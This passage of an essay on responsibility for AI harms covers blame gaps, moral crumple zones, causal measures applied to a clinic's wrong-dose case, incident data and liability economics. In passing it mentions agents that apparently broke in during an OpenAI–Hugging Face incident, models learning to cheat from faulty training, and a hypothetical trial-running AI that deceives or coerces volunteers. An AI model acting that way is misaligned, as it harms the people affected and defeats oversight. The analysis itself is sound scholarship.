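Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues that people look for a gap because their idea of holding someone responsible is too narrow. Part of his case is a dilemma. If responsibility traces back to a human, there is no gap. If it doesn't, and a machine is not an appropriate target for blame, then the demand to blame somebody was a mistake, so there is still no gap.

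The second half of the dilemma won't console many victims. Telling a bereaved family that they are wrong to look for a culprit still leaves them with a death and nobody to answer for it, as Matthias's argument did. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether to call this a gap.

Tigard's account of what blame is for is more persuasive. In a passage that *Find the Gap* quotes, he observes that people often hold others to account because they want better conduct in future, not necessarily because anyone deserves to suffer. His *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* similarly describes how someone who expresses hurt at a friend's carelessness may want recognition, an apology and a change of behaviour. Practices with these aims can adapt to AI, since a company can acknowledge a harm and change how it trains its models even if nobody there could have predicted what the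 model did.

This reply weakens the link between responsibility and control in Matthias's first step. It works for accountability and active responsibility, since a person can owe an explanation or an improvement without having been at fault, but not for culpability, because a useful change in someone's conduct can't make it fair to blame them for the past. Tigard also suggests that people can hold some machines to account by imposing sanctions and correcting their behaviour. Developers do correct models by retraining them, but that doesn't show that they are holding the models responsible, since a mechanic can correct a car's brakes without holding the car responsible.

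### Gaps that might be welcome

John Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, accepts that responsibility gaps exist but questions the common assumption that they are bad. He focuses on tragic choices, in which a person has two obligations and can't meet both. A doctor may have two dying patients, aged 80 and 50, and the time and equipment to save only one. Whichever she saves, she has failed somebody, and the guilt may stay with her for years.

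Danaher describes three ways of coping with a tragic choice. People can persuade themselves that it wasn't tragic, make it and carry the guilt, or pass it to someone else. Passing it to another person only moves the distress, as when a company hires moderators to handle disturbing content for everybody else. A machine can make the choice without suffering, but people gain the full benefit only if they then stop looking for a human to blame, which means accepting the responsibility gap.

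His claim applies only to tragic choices and reliable systems, which excludes most of the harms in dispute. The Hugging Face incident involved no tragic choice, and neither does a clinic's wrong dose. He also warns that people who delegate too many moral decisions may lose the ability to make them.

The hospital could still be held responsible for its decision to delegate, but Danaher gives three reasons why this shouldn't restore all the responsibility the doctor had. First, a decision to delegate can be blameless even when the outcome is bad, much as two parties can reasonably send a dispute to an arbitrator whose ruling then disappoints them. Second, people who recognise how hard the choice was should be slow to blame the hospital. Third, arguably nobody should have borne responsibility for a tragic outcome in the first place.

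The third reason weakens the case for using a machine. If it is unfair to blame a doctor for choosing between two dying patients, her colleagues and the patients' families can stop blaming her now, without a machine. Danaher may answer that they won't, and that argument won't relieve her own guilt, so only a machine is likely to end the blame and guilt. That may be true, but it is a prediction about psychology, and he offers no experiment to support it.

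Danaher also addresses the worry that companies will describe profitable decisions as tragic ones to escape blame. He wants open deliberation before anyone delegates a choice, and suggests social insurance funds to compensate people for unexpected harm. Yet he thinks it is sometimes better if nobody can see how the machine weighed the considerations. The family of the patient who died might forgive the hospital for the choice and still want to know the reasons for it, so even a welcome gap in culpability could create a problem of accountability.

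Danaher's argument is compatible with Matthias's first four steps. It applies to the fifth, which treats accepting the responsibility gap as a drawback, when accepting it may be a benefit for a small class of choices.

### Where blame lands in practice

After real accidents, people usually hold someone responsible. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish, in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), describes how blame tends to fall on the human closest to an automated system, even when that person had little control over it. She names the pattern after the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A person who serves as a "moral crumple zone" takes the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it. The clerk at the building-supply firm could become one if her employer gave her 200 payments to check in an hour.

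The Uber crash of 2018 is a plausible example. A county prosecutor cleared the company of criminal liability, while the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was distracted and partly to blame, but Uber had asked her to watch a car that mostly drove itself, after Uber's engineers had disabled the emergency braking.

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) tested this tendency in five studies, reported in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*. Participants read about a car that killed a pedestrian while a main driver and a backup driver shared control. Each driver could be a human or a machine. In some versions, the main driver was steering safely until the backup swerved into the pedestrian. In others, the main driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the backup failed to step in. In the first two studies, participants rated from 0 to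 100 how much each driver was to blame and how much each had caused the death.

When only the backup driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver far more, and whether the driver was a human or a machine made no reliable difference. Participants blamed the human more when both drivers made mistakes.

| Study | Participants in the comparison | What they judged | How much higher they rated the human |
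|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Crashes with every pairing of human and machine drivers | 16.9 points |
| 2 | 382 | Crashes in cars shared by a human and a machine | 17.5 points |
| 3 | 389 | Shared cars that had to hit either one or five pedestrians | 3.6 points |
| 4 | 375 | Realistic newspaper reports of crashes in shared cars | 10.7 points |
| 5 | 2,000, representative of the US population | The same kind of reports | 2.6 points |

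In the second study, participants also held the machine or its maker less responsible for a crash when a human had a role in the driving. The average rating was 75.6 for a fully automated car, 59.5 for the same failure with a human as backup, and 48.5 with a human as the main driver.

Awad and colleagues worry that juries will be too lenient towards carmakers, leaving them with too little reason to improve their cars. The direction of the result is consistent, and 33 of the 40 demographic groups in the last study blamed the human more. But the difference in the best sample was under three points in a hundred, which is unlikely to decide many trials by itself. Participants also judged invented crashes alone, while a jury hears evidence and argues about it.

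These drivers had at least made a mistake. Later research at Delft University of Technology came closer to Elish's idea. It found that people put most of the blame on the driver of a partly automated car even when the driver could not reasonably have avoided the crash, according to IO+'s *Drivers of automated vehicles are blamed for crashes they cannot reasonably avoid*.

The words used to describe an AI system also affect whom people hold responsible. Epstein and colleagues based *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020) on a portrait that Christie's had sold for about $432,000. They found that people who saw the AI as more humanlike gave it more responsibility for the work. When the researchers described the system as an agent instead of a tool, participants saw it as more humanlike and gave the artist less responsibility and the technologist more.

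This gives some support to the complaint that saying OpenAI's agents "went rogue" moves blame away from the company. The support is weak because the experiment was about art and much of the responsibility moved from one human to another. OpenAI built and ran the agents, so it would benefit only if responsibility moved to the machine. A better experiment would describe the same break-in to some people as an escape by rogue agents and to others as a failed test by OpenAI.

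### What each view makes of responsibility

People who attribute harm to the model can most easily claim that there is a responsibility gap, because they explain the harm by a disposition that training produced and nobody chose. This explanation is close to Matthias's second step. A company might find it convenient, although some statutes now stop companies from arguing in court that their AI acted by itself.

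But the research behind the model view also removes the excuse, because a developer that knows faulty training environments lead to misconduct, and can repair them, meets Matthias's own conditions for responsibility. This could discourage developers from investigating, since one that never does can go on saying it didn't know. Treating a failure to investigate as a fault in itself, at least for companies with the means to investigate, would remove the incentive to stay ignorant.

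Holders of the deployer view deny that there is a responsibility gap, because somebody always chose the system's task, permissions and supervision. But the deployer is an organisation, and the risk is that it will use the employee nearest to the machine as a "crumple zone", someone who absorbs the blame but often has the least power over the system. If the careless building-supply firm dismisses the bookkeeper who found the loss at the end of the month, it has blamed someone who could not have changed the agent's permissions. Before blaming an employee, an investigator should ask whether the employee had the authority to stop the system and enough time to notice that it needed stopping.

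On the market view, blame is often inappropriate, because no single company created the competition between AI laboratories, and each contributes to it through individually lawful and often reasonable acts. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young developed her "social connection model" of responsibility for problems like this, most fully in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011). One of her main examples was the sweatshop. A shopper who buys a cheap shirt has not wronged the woman who sewed it as an abusive factory owner has, but the shopper takes part in the system that keeps her wages low. Young thought that everyone who contributes to such a system shares a responsibility to change it, which they can fulfil only by acting together.

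This responsibility is forward-looking, so it doesn't require proof that anyone caused a particular injury. Young thought that what each person should do depends on their power over the system, how much they benefit from it, their interest in changing it and their ability to organise with others. By these criteria, a leading AI laboratory has a great deal to do, its investors and large customers have rather less, and somebody who uses a chatbot to plan a holiday has very little. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" were doing roughly what Young recommends by acting together, since none of them could change the race alone.

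Young wanted to keep this responsibility separate from blame, because people who feel accused become defensive and stop cooperating. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum objected that someone who has a duty to help change a system and does nothing for years deserves blame for that failure. Her objection seems right. If a laboratory says it can't slow down alone, one can ask it after a year or two to show that it has met with rivals to discuss slowing down together.

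## Whether a harm can be divided among its causes

Showing that several parties are responsible for a harm doesn't establish how much of it each is responsible for. An insurer may have to split a bill between a clinic and a software firm, and a regulator with one inspector available wants to know whose conduct mattered most. Both need a way to measure what each party contributed.

### When either cause would have been enough

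The usual starting point is the "but-for" test, under which an act causes an injury if the injury would not have happened without the act. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, calls it perhaps the most widely used test of causation in injury claims. The test fails when two events occur and either would have been enough to cause the injury. In Halpern's example, an arsonist drops a match in a forest just as lightning strikes. Either one would have burned the forest on its own, so under the but-for test neither caused the fire.

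Judges sometimes face the same problem. The UK Supreme Court's *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* (2021) concerned businesses that had claimed on their insurance for losses during the Covid-19 pandemic. Insurers argued that the few infections near any one business had made no difference, because the government would have imposed its restrictions anyway. The judges disagreed, and imagined 20 people pushing a bus over a cliff when 13 or 14 would have been enough. No single person's push was necessary, but it would be odd to conclude that none of them caused the bus to fall.

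Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl fix the test by letting the investigator change other facts before applying it. If the lightning had not struck, the fire would have depended on the match, so the match counts as a cause. The lightning counts for the same reason. The legal scholar Richard Wright reaches the same conclusion by asking whether the match was a necessary part of some set of events sufficient for the fire.

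An investigator also needs to know how the events unfolded. Halpern discusses a case in which Claire poisons Pamela's tea, and David shoots Pamela dead before the poison can work. Someone who knew only about the poison and the shot could not tell which of them had killed her.

### Two ways of measuring a contribution

These tests sort factors into causes and non-causes, which doesn't help anyone split a bill. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a degree of responsibility for each cause:

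1 / (*k* + 1),

where *k* is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on this factor. If a candidate wins a vote by 6 to 5, each of the six supporters was already decisive, so *k* is 0 and the degree is 1. If the candidate wins by 11 to 0, five other people would have to switch sides before any one vote mattered, so each voter's degree is 1/6. A factor that isn't a cause at all gets 0.

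The 11 voters' degrees add up to almost 2, so they are not shares of a total. Halpern calls the measure "admittedly a naive definition" and considers alternatives in which the degree falls faster as *k* grows.

The degree of responsibility also does not depend on what people knew. Chockler and Halpern measure blame separately, by averaging a person's degree of responsibility over the situations that the person thought possible, or should have. Suppose one of the ten rifles in a firing squad holds a live bullet and nobody knows which. The marksman who fires it has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

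The Shapley value, by contrast, does divide a whole into shares. It began as a way to divide profits among producers who worked together, and researchers now use it to divide responsibility, as *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) describes. To calculate it, one imagines the factors arriving one at a time and assigns the whole harm to the factor whose arrival completes it. Each factor's share is the average of what it is assigned across every possible order. In the 11 to 0 vote, each voter gets 1/11. A factor that never makes a difference, whatever has arrived before it, gets 0, a rule that *Shapley Revisited* (2025) lists among the axioms that define the measure.

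Economists have begun to apply the idea to liability. *Efficient liability assignment under shock propagation* (2026) models losses that spread from one party to another, and its weights for deciding who pays coincide with Shapley values. Parties that suffer losses without passing any on get a weight of zero, which is an assumption taken from strict liability rather than a result of the calculation.

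The two measures can rank the same parties differently. Suppose a harm requires one person's help and the help of either of two others. As *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) explains for a case like this, a degree based on the smallest group that could have made the difference can be the same for all three, because it ignores that the first person belongs to both groups that could cause the harm. The Shapley value takes every group into account, but its shares compare only the parties to one case, whereas Chockler and Halpern meant their degrees to be comparable between cases.

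### A wrong dose with three causes

To see how the calculations work, suppose the model's developer had supplied the clinic's note-taking tool with a filter that put a red mark beside any doubtful dose, and a nurse at the clinic checked the marked notes. The safeguards worked only together, because a mark does nothing if nobody looks at it, and the nurse did not check unmarked doses.

The model then transcribes "fifteen milligrams" as 50 (call this M). The clinic has stopped the nurse's review to save time (D), and the developer has dropped the filter in its hurry to release a new version before a rival does (P). Harm occurs if M happens with either D or P, and here all three have happened.

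Only the model's error passes the but-for test. The clinic and the developer each escape it by pointing to the other's failure. The clinic can truthfully say that a review would have achieved nothing because there were no marks to check, and the developer can truthfully reply that nobody at the clinic would have looked at any marks.

The degree of responsibility avoids this result. The model's error was already decisive, so its degree is 1. The skipped review would have been decisive only if the developer had kept the filter. Because that requires one change to the facts, the skipped review has a degree of 1/2, and the dropped filter does too.

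The three factors can arrive in six orders, and each factor's Shapley value is the fraction of those orders in which it completes the harm. If the model's error comes first, whichever lapse comes second completes the harm, which gives one order to the skipped review and one to the dropped filter. In the other four orders, at least one lapse comes before the model's error, so the error completes the harm. The shares are 2/3 for the model's error and 1/6 for each lapse.

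The model's share is large because either lapse could replace the other but nothing could replace the error. It doesn't mean that anyone was two-thirds at fault. A model can't pay compensation, so somebody has to convert these shares into shares for companies. Adding the shares by company gives the developer 5/6, because it trained the model and dropped the filter, and the clinic 1/6. But if each company is treated as a single participant from the start, the developer gets the whole share and the clinic gets nothing, because the developer's two contributions are enough to cause the harm. An insurer's bill would therefore depend on whether the shares were calculated by event or by company.

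### How the description changes the shares

Now suppose the clinic never decided to stop its reviews. Instead, red marks stopped appearing after the developer dropped the filter, so the nurse assumed the notes were fine and stopped opening them. Suppose too that she would have noticed the wrong dose in any note she opened. The harm now requires only M and D, but P caused D. If the developer had kept the filter, the nurse would have opened the note and caught the mistake. All three factors are therefore decisive, and each has a degree of 1.

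In both versions, the model made the same error, the nurse did no review and the developer dropped the same filter. The versions differ in why the nurse stopped reviewing and what she would have caught, and neither appears in the patient's notes.

The Shapley shares in this second version depend on a further choice. If the skipped review counts only when the dropped filter is already present, the harm needs all three factors and each gets a third. If the skipped review can count without the dropped filter, the model's error and the skipped review get half each, and the dropped filter gets nothing because it never adds anything to the other two. This choice matters a great deal for the market view, because competition usually does harm through somebody else's decision. The second calculation will therefore tend to give competition a share of zero, however strong the pressure was.

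The result also depends on what counts as normal conduct. In a hospital with 100 doctors, any of them could have treated a patient whose own doctor forgot him, but few people would call the other 99 a cause of his illness. Halpern excludes them by comparing what happened only with situations that are at least as normal, and doctors don't normally treat patients assigned to someone else. The law often supplies the norm. Halpern notes that when a seat belt breaks in a fatal crash, a court may treat the belt as a cause of death if it fell short of the legal standard, but blame the force of the crash if the belt met it.

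In the first version of the clinic's case, this rule has the uncomfortable consequence that the clinic's and the developer's degrees both fall to 0 if every developer has dropped such filters. The clinic's degree of 1/2 came from imagining that the developer had kept the filter and the nurse had done her review. If no other developer keeps such a filter, keeping one is unusual, so we can no longer say that the imagined situation is at least as normal as the real one. The developer's degree depends on the same comparison.

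| Description of the case | Measure | Model's error | Skipped review | Dropped filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either lapse would have been enough | Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Either lapse would have been enough | Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Either lapse would have been enough, but no developer keeps such a filter | Degree of responsibility | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The dropped filter led to the skipped review | Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1 | 1 |
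| The dropped filter led to the skipped review, which can't arrive without it | Shapley value | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| The dropped filter led to the skipped review, which can arrive alone | Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

On this reasoning, developers could stop a missing safeguard from counting towards their share of a harm by all abandoning it. Halpern would answer that frequency is only one kind of norm. Moral judgements and agreed conventions count too, so someone who thinks developers ought to keep the filter can treat keeping it as normal even if none of them does. That reply is reasonable, but it means people have to agree on what the developer owed its customers before they can calculate its share.

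Halpern accepts that a case often has no single right description. He sees this as an advantage, because people can then argue about which description fits the facts better. Some of that argument is about evidence, such as when and why the nurse stopped opening notes. The rest is about standards of conduct, and no formula will settle it. The measures can still show whether a verdict depends on the description. For example, in every row of the table, the figure for the model's error is at least as large as the figure for either lapse.

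### What the incident records contain

Although single cases are hard to divide, large numbers of them might at least show which party is usually involved. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent attempt to match incidents with companies, and covers 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases. An AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, read the records and the news articles they cited, then identified the deployer, the provider of the system and the "upstream provider", which supplied the component that failed. It also assigned each incident one of 24 risk types, and had to quote the words that supported every label.

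The researchers mainly studied disclosure. Companies listed in the United States must tell investors about their material risks in filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed both before and after the event, so the researchers could check whether it had warned of that type of risk.

For 950 of the incidents, or half, no company involved disclosed the risk type before or after the incident. For 845, a company disclosed it both before and after. In another 99 cases a company disclosed it only afterwards, and in seven only beforehand. Filings covered the risk types of 67 per cent of system failures but only 2 per cent of harms to society at large, such as disinformation and the concentration of power.

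Disclosure also varied with the company's role. Companies had disclosed the risk type beforehand in 58 per cent of incidents where they provided the system, 38 per cent where they both provided and deployed it, and 24 per cent where they only deployed it. Including upstream providers added 53 incidents and hardly changed the results.

This pattern fits the market view's claim that companies pay less attention to harms that fall on other people, but it is weak support because Allmendinger and colleagues saw only what companies disclosed, not what the incidents cost them. A company may have left out a harm because it cost nothing, or because it preferred not to mention the cost. Companies also seem to have learned little from their own incidents. Of the 972 times a company started disclosing a new type of risk, only 6 per cent came within a year of an incident of that type at the same company.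 Most came after the release of ChatGPT, when many companies added AI risks to their filings at about the same time.

The sample also relies on news coverage, which favours large, English-speaking companies. The comparison leaves out firms that did not file with the SEC, including OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. On 100 incidents, the AI model that did the coding agreed closely with a human coder, scoring 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. But when a second AI model repeated some of the coding, the two models agreed less about deployers (0.66 to 0.84) than about providers (0.86 to 0.92), so even naming the deployer can be a matter of judgement.

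None of these figures divides a harm among its causes. To report results by company, Allmendinger and colleagues assign each incident to its deployers, and to its providers only if they can't identify a deployer. Under that rule, the clinic with the wrong dose would get the whole incident. The rule is a sensible way to avoid counting an incident twice, but if readers took the totals as shares of responsibility, the deployer view would seem to be confirmed because of how the incidents were counted.

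The MIT AI Risk Repository, which supplied the 24 risk types, deals more directly with causes. It collects risks from published frameworks and codes whether each framework presents the risk as caused by an AI system or by people. The first release, in 2024, coded 51 per cent of risks as caused by AI and 34 per cent as caused by people, with the rest unclear or attributed to something else. The collection has since more than doubled, to 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks, so the proportions may have changed. They describe how experts write about risks, not how often harms occur. An entry about a chatbot that gives bad medical advice would probably count as caused by AI, although somebody decided to offer the chatbot to patients.

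Incentives are even harder to find in such data. Reporters can usually name the company whose product or premises were involved, but they seldom know who supplied the parts or what pressure anyone was under. In December 2018, a machine in an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. Allmendinger and colleagues' coding lists Amazon as the deployer and the machine's provider as unknown, because the articles did not include its maker's name. One of the 24 risk types covers a race between developers that leads to an unsafe release. But each incident gets only one type, so if a product fails because its maker rushed it, the coder will probably record the failure but not the rush that caused it.

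Better reporting would fill some of these gaps, but a count of incidents would still not show what would have happened if one party had acted differently. Finding out which kind of party is most dangerous would also require figures on how many systems are in use and how often they work safely.

### Investigations and provenance

Finding out what would have happened takes an investigation. METR wants AI companies to log their agents' misbehaviour systematically, and it wants independent researchers to lead the investigations of the worst cases or at least review them in depth. According to The Decoder, investigators would establish which safeguards were active, whether the agent deceived anyone and whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the root cause, asking whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's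 planned fix would remove it. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, so a narrower one might come first to give the public the basic facts.

One method METR recommends for the most thorough investigations is ablation, which means removing part of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. This applies the but-for test to training, and it can fail in the same way. If two groups of faulty exercises would each have taught a model to cheat, removing only one changes nothing, and an investigator might wrongly conclude that neither mattered. The investigator can also test removing both together, but retraining a large model even once is expensive.

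METR's own investigation of the Hugging Face incident fell well short of this standard. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the investigators took no payment, but OpenAI could redact non-public information, and the agreed scope excluded both the role of training and OpenAI's plans for preventing a repeat.

Investigators would have an easier task if systems kept the right records from the start. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that agents continuously record how each action came about, including which component acted, what it had permission to do and which company was responsible for it. The records should be good enough to measure each party's contribution, trace it through the chain of events and let someone intervene before the harm is done. The paper is concerned with harms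 that arise from combinations, such as when an agent breaks the law by using several add-on tools together, even though each passed a safety review.

Hu and colleagues define a party's contribution as the chance of harm given what happened, minus the chance of harm without that party's decisions and with everything else unchanged. A party is responsible in proportion to its contribution, provided that a reasonably informed company in its position should have foreseen the harm. This condition stops a company from escaping responsibility by choosing not to learn about the risk. Any responsibility left over goes to institutions, such as regulators or standards bodies, that could have prevented the gap but did not.

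This definition of contribution has the same problem as the but-for test. In the first version of the clinic's case, removing the clinic's decision to skip reviews leaves the patient just as likely to get the wrong dose, so the clinic's contribution is 0. Hu and colleagues' rule that complexity must not let a party escape covers only parties whose contribution is above 0. Averaging over different combinations of decisions, as the Shapley value does, would correct this, but someone would have to estimate the chance of harm in many more hypothetical cases.

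The records would be valuable with any formula. Hu and colleagues doubt that companies will do the necessary work voluntarily, because the company that tests how tools behave together bears the cost, while everyone in the market benefits. They therefore see a role for regulation.

In the wrong-dose case, a dated log could show when the developer dropped the filter and when the nurse last opened a note. If she had stopped opening notes a month before the filter was dropped, the missing marks can't have been why she stopped. The log would not show why the developer dropped the filter. That evidence is in release plans, budgets and emails, and Halpern observes that companies often delete emails to hide what they knew and when.

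## Who can prevent the harm at the lowest cost

A court can decide who should pay for a harm without working out how much of it each party caused. Economists who study accidents think the court should ask which party could have prevented the harm, and at what cost. Damages can't undo an injury, but the prospect of paying them can change what companies do beforehand.

The American judge Learned Hand gave this idea its best-known form in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while the man in charge was ashore. Hand compared the burden of a precaution (*B*) with the probability of an accident (*P*) multiplied by the loss it would cause (*L*). Someone who omits a precaution is negligent if *B* is less than *PL*.

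Hand's test requires a court to know what precautions were available and how well they worked. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi looked instead for the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have avoided the accident most cheaply. If that party is strictly liable, meaning it pays whether or not it was careless, it has a reason to work out the right precautions itself. This is attractive for AI because a court will usually know less about the precautions than the companies do.

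Often, though, two parties could each have reduced the risk. The economist Steven Shavell analysed such accidents in 1980. If one party always pays for all the harm, the other has no reason to take care, so a good rule must give both a reason.

### The clinic and the developer in figures

Suppose a wrong dose at the clinic would cause $1,000,000 of harm. The developer can spend $25,000 a year testing how well its model recognizes spoken drug names and correcting the errors. The clinic can spend $8,000 a year on having a nurse read every dose. Either precaution helps on its own.

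| Who takes care | Cost of care | Chance of harm in a year | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | 10% | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Developer only | $25,000 | 4% | $40,000 | $65,000 |
| Clinic only | $8,000 | 6% | $60,000 | $68,000 |
| Both | $33,000 | 2% | $20,000 | $53,000 |

Both the developer and the nurse should take care, because either would fail Hand's test by stopping. If the nurse is already reading the doses, the developer's testing costs $25,000 and prevents another $40,000 of expected loss. If the developer is already testing, the nurse's reading costs $8,000 and prevents another $20,000.

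If only one of them were going to act, the developer should, even though the clinic's precaution costs about a third as much and prevents more harm per dollar. The party with the cheapest precaution is therefore not always the cheapest cost avoider. The margin is narrow, and the clinic would be the better choice if the developer's testing cost $29,000.

Now suppose the two have no contract about harm, and each does whatever costs it least.

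| Liability rule | Who takes care | Total |
|---|---|---|
| The developer always pays | Developer | $65,000 |
| The clinic always pays | Clinic | $68,000 |
| Each pays half | Clinic | $68,000 |
| The developer pays, unless the clinic was careless | Both | $53,000 |
| Each pays only if it was careless | Both | $53,000 |

The equal split fails because the developer gets only half the benefit of its own testing. When the nurse is working, testing saves the developer $20,000 but costs it $25,000, so it stops testing. No other split works either, because the developer must bear at least 62.5 per cent of the loss for testing to be worth the cost, and the clinic must bear at least 40 per cent for the nurse to be worth the cost. Those shares add up to 102.5 per cent. So even a perfect method of dividing a harm among its causes could be a poor guide to who should pay for it.

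The fourth rule avoids this problem by exposing each party to the whole loss. The clinic pays for the nurse because it would otherwise bear an expected loss of at least $40,000. The developer then pays for any harm that still happens, so testing saves it the full $40,000.

The last rule, negligence, produces the same care, but the patient bears the remaining 2 per cent risk. Shavell pointed out that the choice of rule affects how much people do something as well as how carefully they do it. Suppose the note-taking tool is worth $50,000 a year to the developer and the clinic together. Under negligence they spend $33,000 on care and go ahead, although the tool's full cost is $53,000. Under the fourth rule they bear the full cost and give the tool up.

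### When a careless rival takes the sales

Someone who holds the market view could object that these figures leave out the developer's competitors. Suppose testing also costs the developer $30,000 a year in sales lost to a careless rival. Even under the fourth rule, testing now costs the developer $75,000 a year (the testing itself, the lost sales and $20,000 in expected damages), while not testing costs $60,000, so the developer stops testing. But the rival gains the sales the developer loses, so testing is worth as much to society as before.

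The developer will go back to testing if the rule binds the rival too, at least where the rival was competing on price. Being careless would then cost the rival $60,000 and being careful $45,000, so it couldn't undercut anyone by skipping the tests. A rival that wins customers by releasing sooner is harder to deter. If being first earns it $30,000, being careless costs it only $30,000 overall, which is still less than $45,000, so it will keep skipping the tests and pay for every injury. Preventing this requires a rule that makes every developer test, as in the race models.

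It is also hard to hold a company liable for harm that others cause because its progress made them hurry. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants to make liability the main tool of AI policy, but he concedes this point in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). He imagines Meta publishing a model that helps Chinese laboratories catch up, which leads OpenAI to take less care and release a harmful system. He writes that it would not be plausible to hold Meta liable for that harm.

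### How the best rule changes as models improve

The clinic's figures describe the technology at one moment. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, study what happens as it improves. In their economic model, an expert such as a doctor chooses between a safe course and a risky one that may harm someone else. She can buy advice from an AI system. With some probability, called the system's reliability, the advice is correct. Otherwise the system is hallucinating, and its advice is no better than a coin toss. The expert can pay to check the advice, which exposes some hallucinations. The developer can pay to make the system more reliable than existing technology allows, but its customers can't see whether it has done so.

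If the expert is liable, she checks whenever checking is worth the cost. But the developer invests nothing in improvements, because it doesn't pay for harm and can't charge more for an improvement nobody can see. If the developer is liable, it invests, but the expert often checks too little because the developer will pay for the mistake.

Making the expert liable can therefore be the better rule only if it leads her to check the system's advice. De Chiara and colleagues illustrate this with invented figures, so the pattern matters more than the exact thresholds. In their example, a liable expert won't use a system that is less than about 14 per cent reliable. Between 14 and 89 per cent, she checks any advice to take the risk, and above that she follows the advice without checking. Making her liable is the better rule until the system is about 65 per cent reliable. Above that, checking still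 helps, but the developer's investment helps more.

Better checking by experts can lead to less reliable AI. If an expert will catch 80 per cent of hallucinations, a liable developer gains only a fifth as much from each improvement in reliability as it would without the checks, so it may invest less than it should.

De Chiara and colleagues also examine a rule much like the fourth one in the clinic's case, under which the developer pays for harm only if the expert checked. Experts check too often under this rule because checking shifts the liability to the developer. Once the technology is good enough that experts stop checking, the developer is no longer liable and has no reason to improve it further.

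A court could avoid some of this by applying Hand's test afresh as the technology changes. If better training cut the risk at the clinic to 0.5 per cent, the expected loss would be $5,000. The nurse's $8,000 check would then cost more than the loss it could prevent, so the clinic would not be careless to drop it, and the developer would remain liable. Under a fixed legal duty to check, the clinic would be at fault for dropping it even then.

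The model includes only one developer and assumes that both it and the expert can afford to pay. It also depends heavily on the assumption that customers can't see how reliable the system is. If they could, making the expert liable would be enough, because she would pay more for a better system and the developer would invest to earn the higher price. Independent testing that showed customers how reliable a system is could therefore change who ought to be liable.

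### Contracts and companies that cannot pay

The developer and the clinic could also correct a poor liability rule by contract. If the developer alone is liable, it might pay the clinic $14,000 a year to have the nurse read the doses. The clinic would make $6,000, and the developer would also gain $6,000 because it would save $20,000 in expected damages. If the clinic alone is liable, it can pay the developer to test. Where such bargains are easy to make, the liability rule determines who pays for care but not how much care the parties take, as the economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960.

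These bargains are often hard to make. The developer needs to know that the nurse is reading the doses, and De Chiara and colleagues doubt that companies can usually verify this. They add that the law often forbids contracts that limit a company's product liability. A small clinic may also have to accept whatever terms it is offered. Some developers use disclaimers to tell users to check the output, while Microsoft has promised to protect paying customers who are sued for copyright infringement over material its AI generated. De Chiara and colleagues think such a promise can attract customers and commit the company to preventing infringement.

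Liability also works badly against a company that can't pay. Suppose the clinic alone is liable but has only $100,000. Without the nurse, it has a 10 per cent chance of losing that money, an expected cost of $10,000. With the nurse, it pays $8,000 and has a 6 per cent chance of losing the $100,000, for an expected cost of $14,000. The clinic saves money by not checking, and the total expected cost returns to $100,000.

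Negligence would work better here. A clinic that checked would owe nothing, so it would compare $8,000 with $10,000 and pay for the nurse. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a professor at Yale Law School, argues more generally in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that strict liability probably gives companies worse incentives when they risk insolvency. Another solution, which the economists Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier analysed in 2005, is to make the manufacturer pay whatever the user can't.

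Legislators could also require the clinic to carry insurance for the full $1,000,000. To cover its expected costs, an insurer would have to charge $100,000 a year if the clinic didn't check and $60,000 if it did, so the saving would easily cover the cost of the nurse. But this works only if the insurer can tell which clinics check, because a clinic that pays the same premium either way has no reason to do so.

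### Losses too large for any company to pay

Some AI harms could be so large that paying for them would bankrupt any company and its insurers, or so destructive that no court would be left to hear the case. A company that considers only what it might have to pay will take too little care to prevent them. Weil proposes making the company pay for the risk beforehand, through punitive damages (an award on top of compensation for the harm itself) in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse.

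He gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial, can't find enough volunteers honestly and secretly deceives or coerces people into taking part. A hundred of them each suffer $100,000 of harm, so compensation comes to $10 million. The court also finds that using the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion. That risk has an expected cost of $2 billion, so each of the hundred receives another $20 million.

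Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024) gives a formula for each person's award, *S*:

*S* = *N* × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

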